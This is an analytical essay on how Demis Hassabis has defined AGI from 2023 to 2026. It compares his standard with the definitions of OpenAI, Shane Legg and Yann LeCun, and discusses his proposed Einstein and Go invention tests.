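# How Demis Hassabis Worded His Definition of AGI, 2023–2025

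## The core formula: "all the cognitive capabilities" humans have

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system whose ability is general rather than narrow. A chess program is narrow because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. A general system would handle language, planning, science and whatever else came up, roughly as people do. Researchers agree on about that much, but they disagree on how wide a range of things a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and how well it must do each one.

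Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on in the 2000s, after the computer scientist Shane Legg suggested it to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, as the title for a book on machines with human-level ability. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and predicted that AGI would take 20 years. Hassabis, who credits Legg with helping to coin the term, said much later on the 20VC podcast, "I think we're pretty much on track," according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

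Before working in AI, Hassabis played chess, worked on computer games and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, with Hassabis as chief executive. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

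When asked what AGI is, Hassabis nearly always describes it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, though his wording varies. Cognitive capabilities are mental abilities such as reasoning, planning, memory, learning and invention. He says this has been his view from the start.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Hassabis spoke at a Wall Street Journal event on 2 May 2023, where he described AGI as "human-level cognition", according to the news site Cointelegraph. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, covered the same appearance for Fortune and quoted his forecast, "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". The description of AGI in that article is Bove's own: a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human and, a few paragraphs later, one that would be aware of what it says and does. Hassabis does not mention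 awareness in any of the wordings below. His phrase "human-level cognition", if Cointelegraph reported it correctly, gives a level of ability but no range, so it is unclear whether a system with human-level reasoning but no long-term memory would count.

The full formula appears two months later in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder. Patel asked why DeepMind had stayed separate from the rest of Google after the 2014 purchase. Hassabis replied that part of the deal was that DeepMind could go on pursuing general AI, which he described in passing as a system that works "out of the box" on "a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that has, more or less, "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have".

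That sentence contains two standards. "A wide range of cognitive tasks" is a fairly low one, which the chatbots of 2023 could arguably have met, while "all the cognitive capabilities" is very high. Hassabis joined them with an "and", so a system has to meet both, and in practice whether it qualifies depends on the harder one. "Out of the box" adds the condition that engineers should not have to rebuild the system for each new kind of job.

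By January 2025 Hassabis had settled on his usual wording. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, opened by treating AGI and "human-level artificial intelligence" as the same thing. Hassabis answered that he and his colleagues had worked on the problem for more than 20 years with "a consistent view" of AGI as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He then named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory as capabilities that the models of the day lacked. This is about as close as he comes to listing the capabilities he means. He also mentioned the models' uneven performance and their failure to produce new scientific conjectures.

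Between 2023 and 2025, the verb in Hassabis's definition changed from "has" to "exhibit". Read strictly, this shifts the definition from what a system is like inside to how it behaves. The change probably means little, because Hassabis treats behaviour as good evidence of what lies behind it. A year later, he told Kantrowitz that a video model can exhibit an understanding of how liquids and objects move by generating them convincingly.

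The claim of 20 years' consistency is harder to assess. Remarks Hassabis made in 2023 and later are weak evidence of what he thought in 2005, because he could equally have made them if his view had changed and he remembered it as constant.

Hassabis gave the most emphatic version at Davos in January 2026, in an interview published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said an AGI must be able to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the highest creativity of scientists and artists. He then went beyond cognitive capabilities. "On top of that, I'd add in physical intelligence," he said, pointing to the control that the elite athletes at Davos have over their bodies. He said an AGI would have to do all of these things to fulfil the field's original goal.

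The January 2026 wording keeps the formula but adds a physical requirement to the definition. A system that could think anything a person can but had no way of moving anything would meet the July 2023 and January 2025 definitions and fail this one. Hassabis presented movement as an addition, which suggests that he did not think the word "cognitive" already covered it, though a neuroscientist might well say that moving a body is cognition too, since the brain controls it.

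In the same conversation, Hassabis explained what he meant by "general." He said learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI, because "general" means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain. This is different from breadth of skill, since a system could know law, chemistry and Portuguese but be unable to learn anything new.

By October 2026 the wording had returned to its original form. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal profile, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition, with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is Kanchwala's wording, not a quotation, but it includes the range that was missing from the phrase in 2023.

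### Whose words they are

Some well-known definitions that people associate with Hassabis are not his. When CBS's *60 Minutes* profiled his work in 2023 and 2025, the definition came from the programme's narration both times. The 2025 narration described an intellect as versatile as a human's, with superhuman speed and knowledge. The part about versatility is a fair paraphrase of the formula, but superhuman speed and knowledge are additions, because a system can have every human cognitive capability without being faster or more knowledgeable than a person.

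Even the direct quotations may not be Hassabis's exact words. The Verge and Kantrowitz both note that they lightly edited their transcripts for length and clarity. Time and Wired also edited their interviews with him, from April and June 2025. An editor trimming a sentence for clarity may cut a "basically" or a "pretty much", and such qualifiers matter when comparing definitions.

In March 2025 Hassabis briefed reporters at DeepMind's London office, and Burleigh (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years*, quoted him as saying that AGI will "exhibit all the complicated capabilities" people have. The news site The Decoder, which is unrelated to Patel's podcast, published the whole sentence via CNBC in *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, also with "complicated". It is much more likely that somebody misheard "cognitive",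 the word he used in January 2025 and January 2026, and other outlets copied the mistake, than that he had adopted a new definition. Read literally, "complicated" would mean that an AGI didn't need people's simple capabilities, which would be a strange definition. If both articles rely on the same transcript, they count as one source for the word.

A one-word difference between two interviews, such as "has" in one and "exhibit" in the other, proves very little, because an editor or a tired speaker could have introduced it. Hassabis's mention of physical intelligence in January 2026 is stronger evidence of a change in his definition. He spent several sentences on it, gave an example, and described it as an addition.

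### "All" against "most"

Hassabis has kept the word "all" in every version of his definition, which sets him apart from nearly everyone else who has defined AGI, including his own company. In April 2025, with Hassabis as chief executive, Google DeepMind published a blog post on its approach to AGI safety that described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". There is a decent reason for the difference, though nobody at the company seems to have explained it. A safety plan should start to apply early, and a system that can do most of what people do is dangerous enough to plan for, even if it can't write great music.

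*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote without Hassabis, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the paper separates narrow systems from general ones and grades both on six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The grades depend on what a system can demonstrably do, not how it does it. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Competent AGI has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, and the paper treats this level as the best match for what people had usually meant by AGI.

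Hassabis's standard is far higher on that scale. The scientists and artists he named at Davos are well beyond the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so his AGI would have to be at least a Virtuoso in every field at once. It would not have to be Superhuman, because some human has already done each thing he asks for.

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a third standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition again uses "most" rather than "all", and it weighs abilities by what people will pay for them. Processing invoices counts for far more than discovering a new theory of physics, because it makes up a much larger share of the world's wages.

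A hypothetical system shows how much these differ. It beats a skilled adult at 95 of 100 cognitive tasks, which range from drafting a contract to picking up a new card game. It runs unattended for weeks and does most paid work better than the people now doing it. The five tasks it fails all require remembering something learned days earlier, which the system cannot do.

The system in this example is AGI under both OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks", and it can do 45 more tasks than the latter requires. It can do enough tasks to reach the Competent level on the *Levels of AGI* scale, but under that paper's criteria a general system should also be able to learn new skills, so a strict examiner might deny it that level. It does not meet Hassabis's definition, because it lacks one human capability and his formula requires all of them. The example is plausible, since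 Hassabis said in January 2026, when Kantrowitz asked him about models that keep learning after their training, that the technique "has not been cracked yet".

A system could meet Hassabis's definition and still fail another, so his is not simply the stricter one. Suppose a system had every cognitive capability humans have, including the rarest, but thought a hundred times more slowly than a person. Einstein's eight years of work on general relativity would take it eight hundred. It would meet Hassabis's definition, which doesn't mention speed, but it would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter because it would outperform nobody at paid work.

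The word "all" also makes the definition hard to apply. A system fails if it has a single clear gap, but passing is nearly impossible because it would take a complete list of human capabilities, and no such list exists. "Most" would be easier to satisfy, but the result would depend on who wrote the list and whether, for example, "write an email" and "found a new branch of physics" each counted as one task. Hassabis avoids the list by pointing to the human brain, so the standard includes anything a brain has managed.

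### "Watered down"

Hassabis has both declined to use the weaker definitions and complained about them. In early 2025 he said the term was being "watered down" and connected this with the short forecasts then circulating. Someone who uses a weaker definition can predict that AGI will arrive sooner, and a listener who has the stronger definition in mind will think the speaker is predicting much more than they are.

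Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known holder of the opposite view. At Davos, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman had called AGI "under-defined" toward the end of 2025, and had wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" it and were on the way to superintelligence, meaning ability beyond any human's. (This is Kantrowitz's account, and Altman might put it differently.) "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied. He said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that there had always been a scientific definition. Later in the interview, while discussing advertising in chatbots, he asked why anybody who thought AGI was around the corner would bother with ads. This is more of a jab than an argument, since a company that expects AGI in two years can still need revenue in the meantime, and advertising pays for much of Google.

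Altman has the better case on whether AGI is under-defined. According to the blog zbigatron, *Levels of AGI* reviews a series of rival definitions before offering its own principles, and its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that AGI is "often a very controversial concept". Legg and Goertzel, who popularized the term, described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Typically" is much closer to "most" than to "and I mean all". Hassabis has a fairly stable definition, but that doesn't mean the field has one.

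Altman's conclusion doesn't follow, however. Nobody can declare that we have reached AGI if its definition isn't settled. Calling the term "under-defined" supports at most the claim that some systems already meet some definitions, and Hassabis could accept that without changing his position.

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have changed. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz it was three to five years away. He said five to ten years in March, again in December, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), and again at Davos the following month. By October 2026 he had shortened his forecast to two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", Kanchwala reports.

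By Hassabis's own reasoning, a forecast that short should make people check whether he has quietly loosened his definition of AGI. Kanchwala's report gives no sign that he has. In it, AGI still means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and strong scores on narrow tests are not enough. If the report is accurate, he changed his estimate of progress rather than his definition. The same could be true of other people with short forecasts, so a short forecast alone is poor evidence that someone has loosened the definition.

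## Why the human brain is the standard

Hassabis's formula refers to humans, but he usually explains it by talking about the brain. In early 2024 he cited the brain as a reason to believe that AGI was possible. By May 2025 he also treated it as the standard an AGI had to match.

The earlier use appears in *Demis Hassabis*, a February 2024 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who interviewed him for The Verge). Patel asked what Hassabis, with his neuroscience background, understood about human intelligence that other AI researchers did not. Hassabis mostly listed techniques that brain research had inspired, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and experience replay (storing past experiences to learn from them again). He then called the brain "an existence proof that general intelligence is possible at all". Once people know something is possible, he said,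 they can push harder because the question becomes when and not if.

An existence proof is a single known case that shows something is possible. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, but an airliner still counts as a flying machine even though it can't perch on a branch. Likewise, the brain gives researchers a reason to try to build AGI, but it doesn't determine how many of the brain's abilities a machine must reproduce.

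Hassabis also said in that interview that people who practise chess or creative writing become specialists, even though they use general learning systems to get there. That distinguishes the learning system from what it has learned, and his 2025 definition depends on the same distinction.

### The answer at Google I/O

On 20 May 2025, Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin at I/O, the company's developer conference. Kantrowitz said some people in AI wanted to drop the term AGI because overuse had made it meaningless. Hassabis replied that people were conflating two things, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

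Hassabis suggested the term "typical human intelligence" for what a typical person can do, or what "like 90% of humans can do", and said it would matter a great deal for the economy and for products. His two descriptions don't quite match. A typical person is expert in something, a "slice" as Hassabis put it, but the tasks that 90% of people can do don't include any trade's specialist skills, because no trade employs 90% of people. A system at the 90% level could chat, follow a recipe and read a bus timetable without knowing any plumbing or tax law. It would still be worth a lot if it could learn a job the way most people can.

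Hassabis himself uses "AGI" to mean "a more theoretical construct", based on the question "what is the human brain as an architecture able to do". By architecture he means the design that human brains share, not what any one person's brain has learned. He said the brain matters because it is the only evidence we have, maybe in the universe, that general intelligence is possible. A system would therefore have to show the range of things that the best humans in history did, such as Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, who had, in his words, "not one brain, but the same brain architecture". He said that today's systems clearly fell short of this standard.

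Hassabis still treats the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, but he now also treats it as the standard a machine must meet. He moved from the first use to the second within a couple of sentences, without stating the premise that connects them. Legg came close to stating it that December in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast. Even if a machine does what people typically do, Legg said, its builders don't necessarily know all the "recipes and algorithms" behind extraordinary feats. Since nobody knows which features of the brain produce those feats, the cautious course is to require a machine to match all of them.

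That is a decent argument for a demanding test of whether researchers have fully reproduced human intelligence, but a weaker one about what "general" means. Most people never do anything like what Einstein did, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Brin was less strict about the boundary than Hassabis. Asked whether one company would reach AGI and end the race, he guessed that somebody would get there first, but said AGI was "kind of a spectrum" and not "a completely precise thing", so several companies might be roughly in range together. A few minutes later he said Google fully intended its Gemini model to be the very first AGI, which is hard to reconcile with AGI being a spectrum. Hassabis's standard has a sharp boundary in principle, since a system either covers the whole human range or doesn't. But a laboratory approaching that boundary would probably gain the missing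 capabilities one at a time, so its progress would look more like Brin's spectrum.

### Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg makes nearly the same distinction as Hassabis but applies the term AGI at a lower level. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, which is very close to Hassabis's typical human intelligence. His "full AGI" covers the whole spectrum of human cognition, including new theories in physics and great symphonies, and corresponds to Hassabis's AGI. Legg places superintelligence above full AGI and says he has tried to define it several times, always with significant problems.

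Legg said on the podcast that a machine meeting a lower minimum would still fail at things we expect of people. He doesn't set the minimum much higher because many people would then fail to meet it, and we consider people generally intelligent.

A forecast shifts by years depending on whether it is for minimal or full AGI. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His estimate was still 50% in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were announcing that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Legg thought the announcement was premature and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview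 in the Financial Times.

Legg also told the podcast that he had originally proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of study. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, the term came to mean a kind of machine, and it needed a definition that he hadn't given it. He said that was perhaps a mistake. His account casts some doubt on Hassabis's claim at Davos a month later that there had always been a scientific definition, though Hassabis may well have had one in mind.

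### Brains as Turing machines

In July 2025, Hassabis restated the standard in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said the bar had always been high: "can we match the cognitive functions that the brain has". His reasons for thinking the brain is general were that human minds created modern civilization and that brains are approximately general Turing machines.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up the rule for that symbol and the machine's current state. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. Turing showed that one fixed machine can imitate all the others, provided its tape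 starts with a description of the machine to imitate. As far as anyone knows, this universal machine can carry out any calculation that can be done by a step-by-step method.

A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow a universal Turing machine's rules by hand, and so can do whatever the machine does until the paper or the person's time runs out. That limit is the reason for the word "approximately".

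The comparison shows that a brain could in principle do any computable task, but not that it could do those tasks well or within a lifetime. It also reveals little about learning, because a learner has to find the program that a universal machine is given. A home computer from 1982 is also an approximate Turing machine, but it isn't generally intelligent.

### LeCun's objection

Hassabis relied on Turing machines again in December 2025, in a public argument with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. LeCun had said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and our sense of being general is an illusion. He said that "we suck" at chess, for example, because we don't have the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's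 *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun had already told an audience in Paris that Meta disliked the term AGI and found it "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason. He later co-wrote a paper proposing "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. The paper argues that evolution specialized us and that we can't see our own blind spots.

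Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Under that theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. But he wrote that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (the large models behind today's chatbots) as approximate Turing machines.

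Simple arithmetic supports LeCun here. A task with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible input combinations. An arbitrary rule has to give a yes-or-no answer for each one separately, so storing it takes about 10^30 bits. A human brain has perhaps 10^14 or 10^15 connections between its neurons, so nearly all the possible rules are far too big for any brain. But nearly all of them are also patternless noise that nobody has any reason to learn, so Hassabis can fairly say that a system may be general without being universal.

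His Turing machine argument is less successful. Hassabis insists that today's foundation models are not AGI, so if they are approximate Turing machines just as brains are, being one can't be what makes a system AGI. The comparison puts brains, chatbots and the 1982 home computer in the same class, so the definition needs another way to separate them.

LeCun's objection is a bigger problem for the name "AGI" than for Hassabis's definition. "All the cognitive capabilities humans have" is the same target whether or not those capabilities should be called general. But if the brain is one specialized system among many possible ones, it is harder to explain why a machine must share its particular strengths to count as AGI.

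Hassabis replied to the point about chess that it was amazing humans had invented the game at all, along with science and 747s, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a better argument than the one about Turing machines because it rests on things people have done. But nobody invented chess or the 747 alone. Chess grew out of an Indian game from around the sixth century, spread through Persia and the Arab world, and gained its modern queen in Europe in the late 1400s, and thousands of people worked on the 747.

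### Pooling everyone's achievements

No human being would meet the standard Hassabis set at I/O, not even Einstein, who wrote no operas, or Mozart, who contributed nothing to physics. Hassabis plainly knows this, since he said "not one brain". There is a good case for judging a design by its best results. If one cyclist reaches 70 km/h on a certain model of bicycle, that model can do 70 km/h, even if every other owner rides it more slowly.

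The brain's best results depended on outside help as well as on its architecture. Mozart had a father who taught music, Einstein had Maxwell's equations to work from, and Curie had a laboratory and tonnes of ore. People with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without writing anything down. Nobody knows how to separate the effects of culture and schooling from those of the architecture. Hassabis also assumes that Einstein's brain and an ordinary one share a design in every way that matters. That may be true, but some of the difference could be inborn.

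Hassabis's comparison is also mismatched. For humans, he pools billions of brains, each with its own upbringing, but for machines he asks what "your system" can do. Suppose a laboratory trained a thousand copies of one AI design, each in a different field, and every copy equalled the best human in its field but was hopeless at everything else. The design would have matched what the brain's design has done, but no single copy would have all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Hassabis's I/O answer doesn't settle whether that would be AGI.

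In practice the laboratory would probably put all thousand behind one interface and call the result a system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, would allow this because it recommends testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) goes further and suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. That would at least compare a group of agents with a group of people.

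The standard also leaves unclear whether AGI needs physical abilities. Curie's work was physical as well as mental. Hassabis told Fridman he would once have guessed that a machine had to act in the world to understand everyday physics, and that Google's video model Veo had surprised him by apparently learning it from watching. But that remark was about how a system comes to understand things, and six months later he was asking for physical intelligence as well.

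Hassabis doesn't require an AGI to have feelings. At I/O he said an AGI would need to understand emotion, but that giving it something like emotions would be a design decision, and possibly an undesirable one. His standard therefore covers only the brain's cognitive work.

### The definition in writing

Hassabis also said at I/O that he might need to write something about the definition with Legg. In September 2026, he, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with an introductory essay under their three names. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, the essay's definition requires an AGI system to display every cognitive capability that the human brain has. "The human brain" has replaced "humans", so the definition now includes what Hassabis used to offer as an explanation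 of it. Legg has also now signed a definition that describes full AGI on his own scale.

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg but not Hassabis, had published a much more detailed attempt in March 2026. They repeat the core formula almost word for word, then list the faculties involved, which Hassabis has avoided doing. There are ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They offer the list as a starting point, not as the definitive account of cognition.

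To use the list, testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the share of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want educated adults in the sample because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually get from formal education.

The paper describes a possible system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, though still well under half. The median is a modest standard for any one faculty, but requiring it on all ten combines strengths usually found in different people.

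Scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten would be a stronger result, because the system could then match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, so even this score would need further scrutiny. A sample of a few thousand adults with school diplomas is very unlikely to include someone like Curie or Mozart, the kind of person Hassabis wants an AGI to match.

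## Invention as part of the definition: relativity, Go and new conjectures

Hassabis wants an AGI to match people like Curie and Mozart, and he mentions their inventions more often than anything else about them. He distinguishes solving a problem already stated from proposing one worth solving. For example, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and everyone who then looked for a proof was trying to solve the problem he had posed. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," Hassabis told James Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

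He counts this as a cognitive capability because people have done it with their brains. He told Manyika that intuition is implicit knowledge a brain picks up from experience, "not magic", and he thinks an AI system could eventually model it. At the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, he described scientific taste, the sense of which questions deserve years of work, as a mixture of intuition and creativity that separates great scientists from good ones (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He suspected that a machine would have to develop it by running experiments, as graduate students do.

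Solving and proposing overlap more than Hassabis suggests. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving part of a different conjecture. Other mathematicians had proposed and established the connection between the two only in the 1980s. A hard proof usually requires the solver to propose intermediate claims too, so the remaining difference between solving and proposing is who chose the goal.

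### How old the benchmark is

In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones, was something he "always had as a benchmark for AGI". He asked whether a system could invent Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

The "always" is partly right. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) quotes Hassabis telling an audience of television people that "we are a long way from machines being truly creative". In 2018 he lectured at the Royal Academy of Arts on AlphaGo's move 37, which commentators had at first taken for a mistake. *Creativity and AI at the RA* (Chadwick, 2018) reports that he treated the move as an early step on a very long path to creativity. These remarks show that he was interested in the subject, but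 they don't show that he had a test.

Hassabis used both examples before the Kantrowitz interview, during his first appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. He ranked creativity in three levels. The lowest, interpolation, means averaging examples, as when a system that has seen millions of cat pictures draws a typical cat. Extrapolation means going beyond the examples, as AlphaGo did with move 37. The highest level, invention, would mean coming up with Go itself. Later he said an AI would deserve Nobel-type credit if it produced something like general relativity unprompted. But he was answering questions about creativity and prizes, not about when a machine would count as AGI, so the interview is weak evidence that he had always used these examples to define AGI.

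In April 2025 he put current systems on the bottom level. They lacked imagination, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, which drew on his *60 Minutes* interview. He likened them to "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there" and said they couldn't yet come up with a novel question or conjecture. Govindan Rangarajan, the Indian institute's director, later said averaging might persist because training a model on many people's feedback pulls its answers toward the mean. He suggested apprenticing a model to one master scientist instead.

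### The Einstein test

The same month, Hassabis went from using relativity as an example to using it as a test. He gave his usual definition to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, and added, "My test for that, actually, is" whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. In January invention had been one of several missing abilities, but now he was using it to test for all of them.

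He later turned the question into a possible experiment, training a system only on text from before a certain year to see what it discovers. He described this, with a different year each time, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, at the All-In Summit (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), and in the conversations with Manyika and at the Indian institute.

| Occasion | Text ends in | What the system must find |
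|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, July 2025 | 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| All-In Summit, September 2025 (The Singju Post) | 1901 | Special relativity |
| Hassabis and Manyika, early 2026 | 1910 | General relativity |
| IISc, February 2026 | 1911 | General relativity |

In special relativity, from 1905, light has the same speed for all observers in steady motion, so they disagree about lengths and times. In general relativity, from 1915, gravity is the curvature of space and time. Physicists in 1900 were much closer to special relativity than to general relativity. They already had the puzzle that led to special relativity, because an experiment in 1887 had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Hendrik Lorentz also had an early version of the equations.

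By 1911 the library contains special relativity and Einstein's 1907 paper, in which he argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and that gravity should therefore bend light. Einstein had already asked how to extend relativity to gravity, and the geometry he needed had been in print for about a decade. Finding the answer was still enormously hard. But a system with the 1911 library would be solving a problem that somebody had already stated, and Hassabis says that ability isn't enough, so the 1900 version is a much better test of what he says he is looking for.

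He probably didn't make the test easier on purpose. "Say 1911" was how he put it at the Indian institute, and he seems to pick a plausible year each time he tells the story. (The institute's transcript has Einstein finishing in 1950, presumably a slip for 1915.)

Hassabis told Fridman that the system would get everything written up to the cut-off. A million old books of 100,000 words each would come to 100 billion words, only about a hundredth of the roughly ten trillion that today's large models train on. Much of the old text would be novels, sermons and newspapers, and scanning software garbles equations. A model trained on so little might reason badly, so if it failed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was poor reasoning or an inability to invent.

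Engineers could make up the shortage with modern exercises in mathematics and reasoning, but these would bring in modern ideas. Later knowledge can also leak in through reprints, such as an 1895 textbook scanned from a 1925 reprint with a new preface. The people running the test can also give away too much in their prompts. Suggesting that gravity and acceleration might be the same thing reveals Einstein's best idea, and even "find a better theory of gravity" implies that one exists. Einstein had no such assurance, and Max Planck advised him against trying.

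Because any physicist today can recognize general relativity, the test could credit the system with a choice that a person made. If the laboratory ran the system 10,000 times and a physicist picked out the one answer that resembled Einstein's, the physicist would have done the part that takes taste. A fair test would make the system choose its best theory and defend it before anybody looked, perhaps by accounting for the small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century.

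A new theory could not be checked against a known answer. Hassabis told Fridman that his team would take the theory to world experts, and he expected the system to explain its reasoning. He compared this to a chess champion explaining a brilliant move to a player who couldn't have found it but can follow the reasons.

Hassabis has given different accounts of what passing the test would prove. At the Indian institute he called it "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, which calls it the "Einstein Test", quotes him as saying that success "would be AGI". But at the All-In Summit he said only that success would mean "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". He told Fridman that a system should probably manage several such feats in more than one domain, and told Manyika that it would need several even to be a candidate.

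The cautious version is right, because a system that rediscovered relativity might still be hopeless at music or unable to learn a card game, and one success could be due to luck or to later work leaking into its training data. But a laboratory could test the same system on other discoveries. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, so a system with a 1911 cut-off could attempt both. Three discoveries in different fields would be very hard to attribute to luck or a leak.

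### Inventing a game as good as Go

At the All-In Summit, Hassabis asked for a game "as elegant, as satisfying, as aesthetically beautiful as Go". The answer to this Go test can't have leaked into the training data, since the game has to be new. Move 37 doesn't pass the test, because AlphaGo found the move within a game that people had invented, with rules that determined the winner.

In 2022 he had been more specific. The rules should take five minutes to learn, mastering the game should take more than a lifetime, and people should be able to finish a match in three or four hours. The learning time and match length are easy to check. A laboratory could estimate depth by having programs play the game against themselves and measuring how long they kept improving. Beauty is harder to check because it has no score, and Go's reputation developed over thousands of years.

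Inventing a game "as good as Go" is much harder than inventing a decent one, which a computer program has already done. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi produced Yavalath, in which a player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher sold the game.

In July 2025, Hassabis thought a system couldn't handle such an open request. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, did well when people gave it a precise target such as faster matrix multiplication. He doubted that it could have made an advance like the Transformer, the 2017 Google design behind today's chatbots. Inventing the Transformer would also make a good back-test because there is plenty of training text, although keeping later knowledge out would be even harder.

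### After the Millennium problems

Hassabis also told Perrigo he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. He said this would not be enough for AGI, and asked whether AI could come up with a set of conjectures as interesting as those problems.

He was right about the solving, though OpenAI did it before his own company. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,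 also found with AI, followed in November 2026.

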